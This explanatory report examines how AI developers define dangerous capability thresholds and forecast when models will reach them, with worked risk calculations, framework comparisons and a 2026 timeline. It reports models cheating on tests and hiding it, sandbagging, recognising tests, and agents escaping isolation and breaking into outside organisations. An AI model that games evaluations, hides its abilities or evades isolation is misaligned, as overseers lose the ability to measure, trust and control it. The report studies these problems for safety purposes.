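Comparing many organisations at the same moment could replace some of that waiting. Bandara, Yu and Masuda tested this approach on simulated networks in *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (2026). Raw differences between units were unreliable as a warning sign, and sometimes shrank as the tipping point approached because weakening connections made the units more alike. Comparing each unit with its own earlier baseline largely solved the problem, and still worked well when up to 80% of the units were missing. That is encouraging for a study of companies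 or governments, which already differ greatly and would not all take part. But the baselines must date from when the system was far from tipping, so organisations would need to record them before handing much authority to AI.

National statistics already cover labour's share of output and consumer spending. Anthropic's automation index tracks how much of the company's own research is led by AI, but it covers only one company and doesn't measure how well the staff could work without AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe most of their other measures as still to be developed. They cite no regular record of how quickly institutions can take work back from AI, though some organisations may keep such records privately.

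## How dangerous levels of capability are defined

AI developers who measure what their models can do must still decide what level of capability is too dangerous. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that six companies that had promised to publish a safety framework had not done so by January 2026.

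### From an unacceptable outcome to an ability

One way to choose a threshold is to start from the outcome and work back. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, does this for six abilities, which he calls tripwires because reaching one would trigger costly protective measures. (He is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.) His reasoning about basic biological and chemical weapons has four steps:

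1. The outcome to prevent is a catastrophe that has a substantial chance of costing society more than $10 billion, or a smaller but real chance of costing more than $100 billion.
2. In the threat scenario, somebody with a college education but no special expertise makes and releases such a weapon.
3. The bottleneck is expertise. Few people have it, and fewer still would want to use it this way.
4. An AI model would remove the bottleneck if it could advise that person as well as a human expert could.

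The ability in step 4 becomes the threshold, but that threshold is only as sound as step 3. If beginners fail mainly because they lack hands-on practice, a model could give expert advice without adding much danger. Karnofsky also accepts that strict controls on materials and DNA synthesis might keep the risk low whatever a model could do.

He would set a tripwire only for dangers that are difficult to protect against. A company can take easy precautions without waiting for a model to reach a particular level of capability. It needs a tripwire for measures that take years to prepare, such as security good enough to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the model.

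To make each tripwire less ambiguous, Karnofsky pairs it with a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could realistically run. For the weapons tripwire, beginners would attempt harmless laboratory tasks as difficult as making a weapon, some with the model's help and some without. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous ability, but nobody would have a harder test to check, so he thinks the developer should act as though the model had it.

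### Four kinds of limit

A capability threshold is one of four kinds of limit that a developer or government could use. A risk threshold is closer to what people care about, because it limits how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, but these are hard to estimate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) warns that estimates for rare or unprecedented disasters depend on debatable assumptions and may produce a very broad range instead of a clear cutoff.

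Developers mostly use capability as a stand-in for risk, since they can test a model's abilities before releasing it. But such a test doesn't show how many people would misuse the model, what access it would have or how good society's defences are.

A limit on observed harm requires no forecast, because a regulator could withdraw a model once it had contributed to a certain amount of damage. This suits frequent, smaller harms such as fraud. Karnofsky points out that early losses from fraud would prompt banks to improve their defences. But a catastrophe would already have happened by the time the limit took effect.

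Training compute is the easiest of the four to check, and a developer knows it before training starts. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. But compute is a crude guide to danger because better algorithms let developers match the capabilities of a 10²⁵-operation model with fewer operations each year. Raman and colleagues describe compute as a first way to pick out models for closer study, and it is much better suited to that than to deciding which models are safe.

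### A limit worked through

Suppose attackers occasionally try to black out a region's power grid, and a regulator has decided that AI may add no more than $500 million a year to the expected damage. The expected damage per year is the number of attempts per year times the chance that each succeeds times the damage from a success. All the figures here are invented.

| | Without AI | With a new model |
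|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 2 | 6 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.5% | 2% |
| Damage from a success | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage a year | $100 million | $1.2 billion |

The model adds $1.1 billion a year, more than twice the limit. To turn the limit into a capability threshold, the regulator calculates the chance of success that would bring the total to $600 million. With six attempts a year, that chance is 1%, so a model that raised attackers' chances above 1% would be too dangerous to release without safeguards.

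The threshold depends on the number of attempts, which no test of the model can measure. If identity checks kept the number at two, the threshold would rise to 3%, and the model in the table would be acceptable. If there were 12 attempts, the threshold would fall to 0.5%, the success rate without AI, and a model would be acceptable only if it gave attackers no help. Raman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety for this kind of uncertainty, but a margin wide enough to cover it may rule out useful models.

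Expected damage also doesn't show how bad the worst case is. Expected damage of $1.2 billion a year could mean a $10 billion blackout about every eight years, or a $1.2 trillion collapse once in a thousand years. A society might tolerate the first but not the second, so Raman and colleagues advise setting the tolerable likelihood separately for each level of severity.

### The levels that developers use

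OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Models at High need safeguards before release, and models at Critical also need them during development.

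The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, with CB-1 covering known types and CB-2 covering new ones.

| Area | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives a beginner with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process through connected equipment without a person | CB-1: significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons that could be catastrophic. CB-2: gives a well-funded team what it would otherwise need a world-leading specialist for |
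| Cyberattacks | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | No separate threshold |
| AI research | Helps as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher would have in 2024 | Fully automates AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically accelerates AI progress |
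| Sabotage by AI systems | No level of its own | No level of its own | Has enough access, trust and ability to make a later global catastrophe much more likely |

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Jackson and colleagues quote one for cyberattacks, which a model reaches if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This is partly a risk threshold, because applying it requires estimating how much harm the help would lead to. An earlier DeepMind level, which Karnofsky quotes, covers models that significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats. That level is much like OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1.

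The companies agree less about AI research than the table suggests. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical is whether a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. Anthropic's test for acceleration is whether the pace of progress doubles. If better chips and algorithms together normally improved training ninefold in a year, a doubled pace would bring two years' progress in one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Anthropic also requires that automation plausibly explains much of the doubling and that the trend seems likely to accelerate further. If automation tripled the pace and progress seemed likely to accelerate further, that would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's fivefold test.

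Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February 2026 and says it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The earlier wording left open whether the threshold is crossed when progress would have slowed without AI and AI only keeps it steady. In July, Anthropic decided that it is not, even if AI is making research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, because the steady pace might simply continue. This change brings its definition closer to self-sustaining acceleration, which also requires progress to speed up.

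### Dangers outside the developers' lists

Karnofsky's list overlaps heavily with the developers' levels, but it also includes persuasion. His tripwire for persuasion is a dramatic rise in how many people a professional campaign can persuade per dollar spent. A researcher could test this by randomly exposing volunteers to either a conventional political campaign or an AI-run one and comparing how many changed their planned vote. OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework, for instance by restricting political campaigning with its tools, and Anthropic's policy has no threshold for it. This leaves a gap, because a persuasive system could also convince the people who must approve its actions.

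Karnofsky considers the case for cyberattacks weaker than for some of his other tripwires. He cites an estimate that the 2017 NotPetya attack cost $10 billion and thinks many similar attacks could cost tens of billions a year. But better tools for finding flaws also help software companies fix them. OpenAI treats the danger as more pressing, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra became the first model it placed at Critical, as its *Path to Astra* explains.

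Raman and colleagues argue that all such lists are too narrow. They count large-scale discrimination, economic disruption and harmful changes in social norms among intolerable risks, whether these come from misuse, malfunction or many smaller failures combined. This broader definition would include gradual disempowerment, but it would also make thresholds harder to set. Raman and colleagues do not say how much of any of these harms is intolerable. They argue for thresholds that are "good, not perfect" and that err towards safety.

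OpenAI formally tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The measurability requirement is the most questionable, because it excludes any danger that nobody has learned to test for, however severe. OpenAI partly makes up for this with "research categories", which it studies without setting capability levels. These include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, to undermine its safeguards, and to perform differently in a test than in real use.

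### Thresholds for access

Most of the definitions in the table concern what a model can do if somebody gives it the tools, so they cover intelligence and knowledge better than control. The clearest exception is Anthropic's threshold for sabotage, which applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act on their own and to deceive. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a system could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

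A company could cross that threshold without changing the model, for instance by giving 500 copies of it permission to edit the company's training code. To notice this, the company would need a current list of what its AI systems can access, as well as test scores.

OpenAI's framework deals with access mainly through the safeguards it requires. When a model reaches the High threshold for cyberattack capability, the company must protect against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company. The framework says this is because a model that could get around isolation and monitoring and act on its own for long periods might prevent OpenAI from keeping track of every other risk. OpenAI wrote this more than a year before its agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026.

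None of the thresholds in either document includes a numerical limit on a model's access, such as a limit of ten switches for an AI that operates a power grid. AI developers could set similar limits on computing power, money or changes to code, which would still restrict a model even if a test had underestimated its capabilities.

### Vague words, moving baselines and missing attackers

Jackson and colleagues reviewed the cyber thresholds of leading developers and found many of them too vague to apply. When a threshold depends on words such as "meaningful", "material" or "significant", two reasonable people can examine the same model and disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold. A company under pressure to release the model can then choose the interpretation that allows it to do so.

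Some definitions are more precise. Magic, a small AI company, sets its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. One of Meta's scenarios concerns flaws that would take a team of human experts at least a month to find. OpenAI once considered treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on important hacking tasks. It later dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

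Anthropic defends looser wording on the grounds that precise rules go out of date. It used to require a sixfold safety buffer between the models it tested and the dangerous level, but removed the figure in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to justify any particular buffer. Its repeated revisions of the AI research threshold support this argument. But looser wording leaves more to the judgement of the people who apply the rule, so their independence matters more. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and another company official make the final determination. The policy requires outside review if a report on a model past the AI research threshold leaves out important information, or if the company's oversight trust requests it.

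The baseline can matter even more than the wording. Jackson and colleagues say that most frameworks compare a new model with existing AI, which can make a gradual rise in danger look acceptable. In the grid example, suppose every new model added $400 million a year to the expected damage. Each model would stay within the $500 million limit when compared with its predecessor, but the total increase over a world without AI would pass that limit with the second model and reach $2 billion a year with the fifth.

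This criticism applies to some thresholds more than others. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for CB-2. Neither baseline changes when a competitor releases a dangerous model. But Anthropic allows itself to argue that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, its board and the oversight trust must approve, and the company must say publicly if it considers the total risk high.

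Many cyber thresholds also don't specify how skilled the attacker is. An expert may need only a little help to attack a power company, while a beginner may fail even with a lot. Jackson and colleagues list Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google DeepMind as specifying the attacker's skill, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Those two companies do distinguish beginners from experts in their thresholds for biological weapons. Magic, which is not on the list, gives the fullest description: a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power.

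### Putting probabilities on a threat

Jackson and colleagues propose replacing yes-or-no thresholds with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain, such as how good a model is at writing fraudulent emails. Arrows run from each node to the nodes it influences, and every node has a set of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. When new evidence arrives about one node, software updates the probabilities of the others.

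A network with only two nodes shows the method, again with invented numbers. The first node is whether a model writes fraudulent emails as well as an expert, which analysts think is 40% likely. The second is whether an email campaign deceives somebody at a typical company. That chance is 30% if the model is as good as an expert and 10% if it isn't, so overall it is

(0.4 × 0.3) + (0.6 × 0.1) = 0.18, or 18%

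The model then passes a test that an expert-level model would pass 90% of the time and a weaker one 20% of the time. The probability that it is expert-level rises to

(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ [(0.4 × 0.9) + (0.6 × 0.2)] = 0.75, or 75%

With this new figure, the chance that a campaign succeeds becomes 25%. If the company had set its limit at 20%, the test result would have put the model over the limit. A fuller network would add nodes for the number of campaigns, spam filters and the money lost, and could use red-team results, crime statistics and expert opinion.

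One objection to this calculation is that it makes guesses look like measurements. For a new kind of attack, the 30% in this example would probably come from asking experts. If it should have been 20%, the final figure would be 17.5%, and the model would be within the limit. Leaving a route to harm out of the diagram is a worse error than getting a number wrong, because the missing route adds nothing to the total. Precise probabilities can distract people from asking whether they have examined the right scenarios.

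Jackson and colleagues partly answer this by weighting expert opinions by the experts' confidence and letting real data gradually outweigh them. They also expect early networks to be small and to address narrow questions. Their case study, phishing, is a good place to start because it happens constantly and leaves records. For catastrophes that have never happened, a network would still help people see which assumption they disagree about, but its final percentage would be a weak basis for releasing a model.

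### If-then commitments

A threshold affects what happens only if somebody has to act when a model reaches it. An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model gains a certain ability, the developer will have certain protections in place, and will delay the model if necessary. Karnofsky argues that these commitments let companies prepare for dangers without slowing development before the dangers are real.

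An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model only if the model was far enough from the next capability threshold or the stronger safeguards were ready. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and withdrew its unconditional promise to hold back a model until its safeguards were adequate. The company now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

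Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, in which one company's restraint does little good unless others do the same. If a careful developer paused while careless ones continued, they would determine the pace of development, and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

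Whether one developer pausing alone would make the world less safe depends on how its rivals respond. Suppose three developers create yearly risks of catastrophe of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, or about 3.5% in total. If the safest one stopped and its customers and staff went to the other two, raising their risks by a fifth, the total would rise to 3.6%. If their risks rose by only a tenth, the total would fall to 3.3%. Anthropic's policy includes no estimate of this effect. The argument against pausing alone also leaves out the possibility that a pause might persuade governments or competitors to act.

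Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving models that have crossed its AI research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong protections and Anthropic's own are weaker. Neither situation covers a close race against a less careful rival, where the temptation to cut corners is likely to be greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to doing so.

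OpenAI kept a stricter rule on paper. Its 2025 framework requires it to halt development of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework did not specify those safeguards. In August 2026, early evidence suggested that Astra might have reached Critical in cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that this evidence and the Hugging Face attack made its work on safeguards more urgent. The company paused some work and was by then rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. So the threshold helped prompt action, but OpenAI had to decide what protection was enough when it already had a model it wanted to release.

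### Limits for the whole industry

Common thresholds would reduce the collective action problem, because a company that stopped at one would know that its rivals had to stop there too. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September as a reason for common standards.

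OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the *n* pieces of text that actually came next, then

Perplexity = 1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

If a model gave three successive pieces probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product would be 1/64. The cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity would be its reciprocal, 4, the same as if each piece had been one of four equally likely options. Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1.

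NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity has the advantage of changing smoothly as models improve, whereas a model can reach the maximum score on an ordinary test. But a model may predict text well because it knows many facts or because it reasons well, so perplexity mixes knowledge with intelligence. It also doesn't measure control, and a perplexity of 4 doesn't show how far a model exceeds people at research or persuasion, which is what the proposed limits are meant to govern.

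According to the Greek news site InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. Outsiders can't check the values OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.

For the first limit, OpenAI would make permission to continue depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI says this becomes harder as models improve. The condition is sensible because it directly concerns human oversight and would remain relevant even if perplexity turned out to be a poor measure. But the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have. Without enforcement, a company that stopped at a limit would have to trust its rivals to stop too.

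## How to detect a threshold before it is crossed

A limit on dangerous abilities helps only if somebody notices in time that a model is approaching it. Developers and outside researchers test models directly, extend past trends, use small models to predict what large ones will be able to do, run trials with human participants, and study near misses. Some of these methods can be used to forecast years ahead, while others yield results about models that are already out of date.

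### Tests with an alert threshold

A dangerous-capability test gives a model tasks that stand in for a harmful ability, such as breaking into a copy of a company's network, and counts how many it completes. The score shows what the model can do on the day of the test. To get advance warning, a developer sets an alert threshold below the dangerous level and starts preparing when a model reaches it.

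*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro passed Google's early warning level for cyberattacks in March 2025. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within a few months, so it sped up its work on safeguards and began to set up a response plan. The warning prompted this work before the danger arrived, as it should, although Google had chosen both levels itself.

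An alert set at a particular test score gives advance warning only if scores rise gradually. In AISI's test on a heavily defended network, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. An alert set at a 50% success rate would have gone off only once a model could already carry out the attack. Testers can get an earlier warning by scoring each stage of an attack separately, so that a model that completes six of ten stages scores higher than one that completes two.

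### Turning a score into warning time

The warning an alert gives depends on how fast models improve. If an ability doubles every *D* months, a model that is now at level *L* will reach *L* × 2^(*t*/*D*) after *t* months. Setting this equal to the threshold, *H*, and solving for *t* gives

Warning time = *D* × log₂(*H* ÷ *L*)

where log₂(*H* ÷ *L*) is the number of doublings still to go. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can do hacking tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. Today's best model manages 10-hour tasks, a quarter of the threshold, and the figure doubles every four months. Two doublings remain, so the warning time is eight months.

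The model may be more capable than its score suggests. Elicitation means using prompting, tools or further training to get a model to show its full ability. If a determined hacker could get the same model to do 20-hour tasks, the test measured only half its true ability, and four months remain until the threshold. A gap of this size always shortens the remaining time by one doubling period, however far away the threshold is, so it matters most when little time is left.

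Infrequent testing shortens the warning further. A company that tests every three months may not discover that a model has passed the alert until almost three months afterward. This delay and the elicitation gap would together cut the eight months of warning to about one.

Eight months is enough time to put some safeguards in place but far too little for others. A company can cut off a model's internet access in a day, though keeping it cut off is harder, as OpenAI found in September. Karnofsky expects protection against theft by foreign spies to take years.

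Developers can also use the formula to decide where to set the alert. If a safeguard takes two years to build and the ability doubles every four months, the ability will double six times before the safeguard is ready, so the alert has to go off at 1/64 of the threshold. In the hacking example, it would go off when a model can do tasks of about 38 minutes. Allowing for tests that find only half of a model's ability would lower the alert to 19 minutes. With an alert this early, a company has to spend money on a danger that still looks remote.

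### Extrapolating the trend

The formula works only with a quantity that doubles at a fairly steady pace, and METR's time horizon is the best-known candidate. METR records how long skilled people take to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the tasks to AI models and fits a curve that shows how success falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

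A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. A hacker who can keep trying may be content with a 50% success rate, while somebody who wants an AI to run a power grid needs far more than 80%.

METR (2026) published three doubling times in January, each for a different period of the same history. The last three columns below apply them to a model at a quarter of a threshold, to the same model if tests show half its true ability, and to a five-hour horizon, which is roughly what the best model had at the end of 2025.

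| Trend since | Doubling time | Warning at a quarter of the threshold | Warning if tests show half the ability | Five-hour horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 12.9 months | 6.5 months | 18 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 8.6 months | 4.3 months | 35 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 5.8 months | 2.9 months | 87 hours |

Forecasts become more uncertain the further they extend a trend. The fastest and slowest of these forecasts differ nearly fivefold after one year and 23-fold after two. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, largely because the tasks had changed.

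*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes one forecast made with this method. The forecast started from the five-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but because recent progress might have been faster, the forecaster raised the central guess to 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after its predecessor, when most of 2026 was still to go. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, half the central guess.

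METR updated its measurements in November, using longer tasks. Faisal (2026), relying on a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week would be at the very top of the forecaster's range, but the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

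These figures also give a check on the 38-minute alert. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, at about 40 minutes. Astra came out 21 months later, so an alert at o1's level would have given nearly the two years that the slow safeguard needs.

### Whether the trend holds for real work

Critics think the horizon exaggerates what AI can do outside a test. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer scores every task, no other agents interfere, and few tasks penalize mistakes or limit the resources a model can use. METR itself listed these differences from real work. Naam compares the horizons with companies' records of their own work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% success, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the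 one inside Google. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months.

In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update on its own research, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. A model with a horizon of a week should find such tasks easy. The success rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. If researchers give the agents harder tasks as they improve, these rates will understate the improvement.

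The best measure depends on the threshold. For the automation of research, OpenAI's records are more relevant, because research requires choices that no computer can score. Hacking is more like METR's tasks, since an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked. The main difference is that METR's tasks don't include defenders who notice failed attempts.

METR has begun to test judgement as well. In the November update, it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that AI can't yet replace people in some parts of research, but they don't show how long that will last.

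### Predicting from small or half-trained models

A developer can train a series of small models, measure how a score changes with size, and predict a much larger model's score before paying to train it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the classic case. OpenAI used models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text. It also forecast GPT-4's score on part of a coding test. But on another task, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, and GPT-4 reversed that trend.

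This method gives notice of roughly the length of a training run, often a few months, plus the time before the run starts. It is reliable for general measures such as text prediction, but much less so for a particular dangerous skill. It also does not account for anything the developer adds after training, such as better tools. Tests on a half-trained model give less notice, but they measure the actual model, and the developer can still stop or change the run.

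Behaviour that is too rare to appear in an ordinary test needs a different kind of forecast. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) found that results from a small test could predict whether harmful behaviour would emerge in up to a thousand times as many uses, well beyond what could be concluded from seeing no failures in a test of the same size. The forecast assumes that later uses resemble the tested ones, so it would not have covered the case in which Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during a security test that somebody had accidentally connected to the internet.

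### Trials with people

A trial that compares people with and without an AI model measures how much the model adds to what people can do. Test scores and people's own impressions only allow a guess. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that in informal polls at Anthropic, staff who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR estimated that the company's overall progress had become about twice as fast. The two figures measure different things, but a company that based its alert on staff opinion would be relying on a very uncertain number.

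Good trials are too slow to give advance warning about the newest models. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025 and appeared in 2026, when those models were at least half a year old. If ability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 2.8 in half a year. Trials are still useful because they link test scores to danger. If one trial finds that a model scoring 60 on a biology test doesn't help beginners, and a later trial finds that a model scoring 80 does, the developer knows to set the alert at 60 or below.

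### Near misses

A near miss is an incident that could have done serious harm but did not. It can reveal a weakness in the model or its safeguards that nobody thought to test for. Nobody can tell how much warning it gives, since the next incident might come the next day and might be just as mild or far worse.

A near miss is useful as a warning only if someone finds it. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, from Anadolu Agency, reports that Anthropic disclosed the break-ins on 30 July 2026, although the earliest dated back to April. The evidence went unread in the records for three months, when it could have helped other companies check their own test environments.

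Developers can turn a near miss into a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that the company designed in response to the Hugging Face break-in. Astra never went beyond its authorised target in that test, but it did attack out-of-scope software in AISI's simulation. A company that fixes its last failure therefore risks mistaking the fix for general good behaviour.

### When the measurements fail

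METR's tests started to become too easy for the most capable models during 2026. Of the 228 tasks in its January set, 31 would take a person at least eight hours, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. Once a model can do most of the hardest tasks, too few remain to measure the limit of its ability. Lee reports a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours for the length of tasks Claude Opus 4.6 could do. If that length doubles every four months, the difference between those figures is 15 months of warning.

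The next measurement was less reliable because the model cheated. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited bugs in the test software, extracted answers it was not meant to see and tried to hide what it had done. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model's time horizon could be anywhere from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored those attempts. At the same pace of growth, going from the lower figure to the higher would take more than 18 months. METR considered none of these values reliable, but still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, even with longer tasks added.

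A test can also be too hard to give any warning. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best model scored 0.5% in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Nobody could have predicted from the March score how soon a model would reach 62.7%, because scores near zero don't show how fast models are improving.

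On the same day in September, Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages what the model remembers. The ARC Prize Foundation treats the 62.7% score as the fair comparison between companies, because its standard harness gives none of them an advantage. Only the higher score would have triggered an alert set at 90%. That score is more relevant for detecting danger, because an attacker will use whatever software works best.

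Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In one experimental training run, a model's rate of recognising tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. Recognition makes a good result harder to trust, though it does not prove that the model changed its behaviour. A model may also recognise a test without revealing it. Sol's clumsy cheating led METR to conclude that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

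A model could deliberately do badly on capability tests to seem harmless. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained models to hide their abilities in certain tests, and a second team could not reliably tell them from ordinary models. Further training on a single correct example restored the hidden ability every time, but it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. This ambiguity hardly matters for a capability threshold, which depends on the score a model can reach, whatever the reason it did worse before. However, these models were trained to underperform, and the further training might not work on a model that learned to do so by itself.

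### OpenAI's cyber levels in 2026

OpenAI's move from High to Critical is the best-documented case of a developer approaching and crossing its own threshold. The dates come mainly from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* and *Path to Astra*, Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Event |
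|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI treats a model as High in cyberattacks for the first time, as a precaution |
| June | GPT-5.6 Sol | METR reports more cheating than in any other public model it has tested |
| 11–13 July | Agents in a hacking test | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 7 August | GPT-6 Astra, unreleased | OpenAI "cannot rule out" Critical and pauses work on Astra that lacks stronger controls |
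| 18 August | OpenAI's latest models | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks and is holding back its largest planned run |
| 28 August | OpenAI's next large run | Training begins |
| 1 September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI places the model at Critical |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Release begins, with the strongest hacking abilities restricted |
| 20 September | A model in training | The model gets past network isolation, and OpenAI stops training and testing its most capable models for 11 days |

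OpenAI had a good deal of warning before July. Five months earlier, it had classed a model as High, and it had already recognised in its framework that such a model might get around isolation and monitoring. In June, METR described a current OpenAI model that had broken the rules of its tests and tried to hide it. METR praised OpenAI for catching the cheating through its own monitoring. It was also somewhat reassured that the cheating was obvious, since more serious misbehaviour should be even easier to catch. After the July attack ended, OpenAI took a week to find that its own agents were probably responsible.

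The failure in July was mainly one of safeguards. The capability threshold had been triggered, but the protection it required depended on isolation that failed. The attack also doesn't prove that OpenAI's models were already at Critical, since that level requires more than one break-in at a company that hosts AI models.

The step from High to Critical took just under seven months. A developer that used High as its alert for Critical would have had time to improve its monitoring and permissions, but not to finish a safeguard that takes two years. The more specific warning, "cannot rule out", came only 25 days before Critical, and OpenAI was still deciding what protection was enough.

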